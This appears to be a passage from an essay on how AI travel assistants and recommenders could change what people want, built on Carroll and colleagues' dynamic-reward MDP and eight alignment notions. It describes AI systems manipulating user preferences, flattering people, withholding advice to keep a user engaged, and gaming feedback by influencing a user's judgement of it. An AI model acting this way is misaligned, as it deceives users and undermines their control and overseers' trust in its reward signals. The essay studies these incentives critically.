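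Hawkins and Armantalab object that prediction alone can't reveal how people will respond when a policy changes, because models that fit equally well can imply very different responses. Suppose one model gives each dollar a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5, with a different constant for the bus so that both predict a 62% chance that Jane drives. If the bus has always cost $2, no amount of data on her ordinary mornings can distinguish the two models. If the bus becomes free, the first model predicts a 57% chance that she drives and the second predicts 38%.

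They propose that planners keep using AI to help measure and test possible mechanisms, which behavioural theory should specify. But they offer no experiment of their own, and a model with an explicit mechanism can still be wrong. Both models in the free-bus example have explicit mechanisms, and at least one of those models is wrong. A language model may also have learned something from its training text about how people respond to prices, even if nobody can write it down as a formula.

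A forecasting contest could test the two views. A city could make buses free in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods and cut fares slightly in others, within the range of past changes. Before the changes take effect, teams using logit models, goal-based models, random forests and language-model travellers would receive the same travel records and publish their forecasts. The records should contain no earlier free-bus trials, and the language models should be trained before any results come out.

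The city should score the forecasts on how well they predict the change in travel relative to neighbourhoods where fares stay the same. Scoring individual trips would be misleading, because if free buses cut driving from 62% to 57%, a forecast that nothing will change is still right about most people. With 1,000 commuters in each group, the difference between groups would have a standard error of about two percentage points. A sample that size could easily distinguish a fall to 57% from a fall to 38%, but distinguishing 57% from 60% would take many more people.

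If Hawkins and Armantalab are right, the purely predictive methods should forecast the effects of the small fare cut about as well as the other methods, but do worse on the free buses. If language-model travellers forecast both changes equally well, in several cities and for several kinds of policy, planners would have little practical reason to require a model with an explicit mechanism. The contest should also run for at least a year, since a method could predict the first month correctly and still miss the habits that form afterwards.

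## When the planner can change what people want

Suppose a travel assistant could predict perfectly that a month of well-chosen messages would make Jane, who now prefers to drive, prefer the bus. Whether it should send them would still depend on whether it is supposed to serve her current preference or the one she would have after reading them.

Carroll and colleagues designed the dynamic-reward MDP to make this choice explicit. It has five parts:

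⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S and A are the sets of states and actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of mental states the person could be in, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next world state and the person's next mental state, so one action can change both. An ordinary MDP is the special case where Θ has a single member.

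Any θ can score any event, whenever the event happens. The model can therefore represent both what Jane thinks today of a bus ride she might take next year and what she will think of it then. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

They measure influence against a policy of doing nothing. A machine influences Jane if her preferences evolve differently from how they would have without its actions. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences her. The definition includes unintended side effects. For a travel assistant, doing nothing means sending no messages. A video site has no such obvious baseline, because it has to show something.

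### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob scores these actions differently depending on who he is at the time:

| | Machine does nothing | Machine shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

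The two scores for doing nothing come from another example, about a personal trainer, that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

Suppose the machine maximises reward as Bob feels it at each moment. If it shows him conspiracy theories at each of H steps, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores 100, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three, influence scores higher, 100 to 30, and the gap widens with each further step. A table in the paper's appendix lists the influence as optimal at every horizon, but the two-step scores contradict that.

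Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as his usual self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his preferences, the best policy under this scoring is to keep him one, and to make him one again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the machine has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one.

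A machine that serves someone's initial preferences can also have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. A machine that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him writing, even though he then loses 10 points per step according to the preferences he has by that time.

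A variant of the Overcooked game shows both problems. The human cook likes delivering onions and delivering plates to different degrees, and doing either job makes her like it more. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a cook who loves delivering onions can enjoy more deliveries. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises her enjoyment at each moment has a reason to block the plates until she gives up on them and learns to love delivering onions. A robot that serves her initial tastes has a reason to keep her away from onions, in case she comes to like delivering them.

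### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose preferences score the machine's actions. The last two columns show the best policy over a long period when Bob starts as his usual self and Derek as an aspiring poet:

| Notion | Preferences that do the scoring | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Influence him | Leave him alone |
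| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Influence him | Influence him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the machine | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the machine may not alter how they evolve | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
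| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Influence him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward scores the machine's actions by the preferences the person ends up with. This is plausible because people can often judge an experience best once it is over, but it gives the machine the most freedom to manipulate them. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100 by his final preferences, while leaving him alone scores 10.

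The natural shifts notion avoids locking Bob in because it lets his preferences develop as they would have anyway. But it gives the machine no credit for helping him develop better ones, and it works badly for Derek, whose ambition would have lasted if nobody had encouraged him. Natural shifts aren't necessarily neutral either, since Jane would still see car advertisements without a travel assistant.

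Constrained real-time reward rules out influence completely. This protects both men but also forbids much of what tutors and therapists are meant to do. Myopic reward stops the machine from planning ahead, which makes it less capable and still doesn't protect Derek. Privileged reward works only if the designers choose well. If they choose Derek's ambition, he ends up in the same unhappy career.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the machine's policy to score at least as well as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that can't be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every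 version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the machine may encourage either career.

Few situations are this convenient. In Bob's case, even a single act of influence makes things worse by the preferences of his usual self, so only inaction passes ParetoUD. Inaction always passes, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend it in practice.

The personal trainer example makes the objection more serious. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Her tired self scores a nudge at −100, while her energised self scores it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's case has the same scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. ParetoUD stops the AI from making Bob a conspiracy theorist, but also from getting Diana to exercise. Optimising real-time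 reward leads to both. Some people would say the trainer should leave Diana alone too, but anyone who thinks the cases differ needs information that the scores don't contain.

### How far ahead the machine plans

How far ahead an assistant plans can determine whether it tries to change Jane's taste in transport. Suppose she rates the bus 3 points below the car and likes it half a point more after each ride. Suppose also that the assistant could get her onto the bus every day, and that it maximises her total reward, scoring each ride by her taste at the time. Over ten working days, the bus would total 7.5 points less than driving, so an assistant that plans two weeks ahead leaves her in her car. Over fifteen, the bus would total 7.5 points more, so one that plans three weeks ahead has a reason to change her taste. By her original taste, those fifteen rides would total 45 points less than driving.

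Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for real-time reward. It covers finite, deterministic settings where the person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If her long-run average reward can be higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough. A short horizon can also prevent influence that takes many steps, because the machine never gets far enough in training to learn it.

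But short horizons can encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next click will favour it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon, though, might make it worthwhile to build addictive viewing habits, which take time to form.

The incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone gains 1 point every step. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

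It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may look short-sighted even if it chooses each one by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the same policy as a system that plans the session from the start. Similarly, an assistant that picked each morning's message by predicting Jane's bus trips over the next year would have a one-year horizon, even though it chose only one message at a time.

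### Why a fuller description of the person isn't enough

Earlier, putting Jane's habits and skills into the state let a fixed reward function cover her changing behaviour. The same approach works here up to a point. The state can include θ, and one large reward function can then assign a number to every combination of circumstances and mental state. The resulting model may predict very well how Jane will change and what she will choose afterwards.

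Someone still has to choose the reward values. If the assistant puts Jane on a bus that she dislikes now and will enjoy later, the reward function needs a score for that ride, and her present and future selves would give different ones. Using the preferences she has at the time is real-time reward again, with all its problems. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP with the history in its state can represent the choice. So a fixed objective can express any answer about whose judgement counts, but that answer has to come from outside the model.

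A machine that maximises real-time reward can even act against the wishes of both versions of a person. In another example from the paper, her first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her second self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the machine left her alone. But her second self scores both options higher, so the machine gets more reward by changing her and keeping her that way until the last step.

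That calculation assumes that a point means the same to both selves, which is doubtful. The logit rule measures utility in units of noise, so Jane's estimated utilities would spread out if she merely became more consistent. A machine that added them up over time could wrongly count this as a change in how much she cares. Letting each self adjust its scores doesn't help, because Bob's usual self could make his objection large enough to outweigh years of later enjoyment, the conspiracy theorist could raise his scores in reply, and so on indefinitely.

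The dispute over whether tastes are stable matters more here than it did for prediction. Stigler and Becker would suggest that Jane always liked reading on her way to work and only needed practice at doing it on a bus. In that case, her present self would probably approve of the change if she understood it. But if the messages gave her a new taste, her present self may have no reason to approve, and the assistant would be overriding what she wants.

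### Do existing systems have these incentives?

Carroll and colleagues argue that several common ways of training AI correspond roughly to the notions they criticise. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement count clicks, which depend on users' states of mind at the time, so this training resembles real-time reward. Chatbot developers often train on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles final reward, or myopic reward if each answer is treated as a single step. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot for long conversations resembles initial reward. If a therapy chatbot learned what its user valued while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it could keep encouraging those patterns.

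These comparisons make simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can work out each person's state of mind. But some of the behaviour they predict already occurs. Chatbots trained on ratings tend to flatter people, and recommenders have promoted clickbait. In a milder case, the simulated adviser in *When not to help* withheld some advice to keep its user engaged.

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, collects evidence that platforms influence people on a large scale. In a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, changing what appeared in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people randomly chosen to leave Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

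I think this is good evidence of influence but weak evidence about incentives. People can express different emotions without wanting different things. Leaving Facebook removes friends' posts and advertisements as well as the ranking algorithm, so the study can't isolate the algorithm's effect. A more direct test would be to train one recommender to maximise clicks today and another to maximise use over several months, assign people to them at random, and later ask both groups, away from the site, what they would like to watch. A difference between the groups would show that the training objective had affected their preferences.

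### Endorsement, consent and roles

One reply is that a machine should serve the preferences people would endorse on reflection. In its most ambitious form, this means what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a kind of privileged reward and doubt that anyone can use it, because nobody can put people in that ideal state and ask what they want.

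*Constructive Alignment* offers a more practical version. It accepts that AI will change people and puts limits on how. One limit concerns regret. Let D measure how strongly a person, judging by her final preferences θ_T, would have preferred some readily available alternative to the history τ that actually happened. The machine may follow a policy only if:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here ε is the amount of regret the designers will tolerate. Another limit applies to conflict between a person's layers of preference, which range from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and values. For example, a message that made Jane ashamed of driving but did not make the bus more appealing would increase the conflict between what she wants and what she values.

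Neither limit would protect Bob, because once he has become a conspiracy theorist he regrets nothing and may have no inner conflict. They may also fail to protect Alice, the user in Carroll and colleagues' opening example. She asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, but it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her does. She ends up content, eating fast food without guilt. Stopping the assistant would depend on the proposal's other limits, which aim to keep people's beliefs grounded and to set bounds on manipulation.

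Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of it both before and after. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to whole policies. Pettigrew also lets people give weight to the values they hold at other times, which makes his test less strict. A tired Diana could approve of the nudge even while she disliked it, if she gave weight to the values she holds when energised.

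Consent could provide the information missing from Diana's scores. In the basic dynamic-reward MDP, a person can score the machine's actions but cannot directly score changes in her own preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that she can. Diana could then tell the trainer on Sunday that she wants it to push her on tired evenings, and Bob could say he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist.

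But people change their minds about consent too. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her earlier instruction pointless. A cooling-off period might be a reasonable compromise for fast food, where a day's delay does little harm, but it would be a poor rule for someone who wanted to leave a frightening therapy session.

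An older argument, from Paul and other philosophers, is that no one can make an informed, rational choice to become a different person, because the standards for judging the choice change along with the person. This seems a serious problem for career changes and religious conversions, but a much smaller one for a commuter who is considering a month on the bus and can go back to driving.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than people's preferences. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change.

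This distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. People expect a trainer to push them when they are tired, but they don't expect a news service to draw them into conspiracy theories, so the standards for the two roles differ even though the scores match. The hard part is then writing the standards. Drivers, bus passengers and the city would all have a stake in a travel assistant, and they might disagree about how hard it should push. I still think roles are the most promising of these replies, because people already accept different kinds of influence from a teacher, a doctor and a salesman without first deciding which version of themselves is the real one.

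### What would make a travel assistant's influence acceptable?

All eight notions assume the machine is trying to serve the person, but Copter's objective is the city's energy use. Mohan and colleagues say the aim is to "perturb human cognitive system" so that the traveller chooses a sustainable mode. Jane's enjoyment of a trip counts only insofar as it affects how likely she is to accept the trip.

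In the earlier example, Jane scores the drive at −35 and the bus at −38. An assistant could raise the bus to −32 by helping her enjoy reading on it, or lower the drive to −40 by making her feel guilty about her emissions. She takes the bus either way and the city saves the same fuel, so an objective that counts only energy rates both outcomes equally. But by her own scores at the time, she ends up 3 points better off than before in the first case and 3 points worse off in the second.

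Copter as built has little scope to change what people want, because it chooses one trip at a time and uses a fixed model of adoption. A version that learned from its results and maximised energy savings over a year would have much more. Mohan and colleagues also planned to tailor the wording of messages to each person based on their persuasion questionnaire, which covered topics such as obeying directions, returning gifts and keeping promises.

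Some tailoring seems harmless. In the paper's example, because Jane cares about the environment, Copter tells her how much she can reduce her emissions, which gives her a relevant reason to take the bus. A message designed for someone who tends to obey authority is different, because it would work just as well if the bus were a bad idea. The survey is also a weak basis for such messages. Drivers who agreed more strongly with its item about doing favours were less willing to accept suggestions, the opposite of what one would expect if the item measured persuadability.

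People are mostly responsible for these choices. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes the action an algorithm selects from the way designers present it. An algorithm may select the bus over walking, but someone at the company or the city decides whether the message arrives fifteen minutes before Jane leaves, whether it mentions her neighbours and how easily she can turn it off.

The city can fairly reply that Jane's preferences aren't the only ones that matter, because her driving delays other people and pollutes their air. That is a good argument for a toll but a weaker one for secretly changing what she likes, because a toll charges her openly for the harm and lets her decide what the drive is worth.

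Most Stockholm residents opposed the city's congestion charge before the trial and most voters supported it afterwards, so a rule that required approval both before and after would have blocked the charge. But few people would call the trial manipulation, since the city announced it, ran it for a limited time and then let people vote.

A travel assistant could use much of this approach. It could tell Jane at the start that its purpose is to save energy for the city, and ask whether she would like to try the bus for four weeks. During the trial it would give her only true and relevant reasons to take the bus, and the messages would stop when the trial ended. A month later, someone could ask whether she was glad she had tried it. If she agreed beforehand and is still glad after a month without messages, I can't see much to object to, even if her tastes have changed. If she refuses the trial,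 the assistant should leave her alone, though the city can still charge her for using the road.

The developers would have to avoid using that last answer to train the assistant. A system that earned reward whenever Jane said she was glad could earn more by influencing her judgement as well as her commute. It would be safer to give the answers to the people who decide whether to keep running the assistant, although they would also have some temptation to influence her judgement if their budgets depended on the results.
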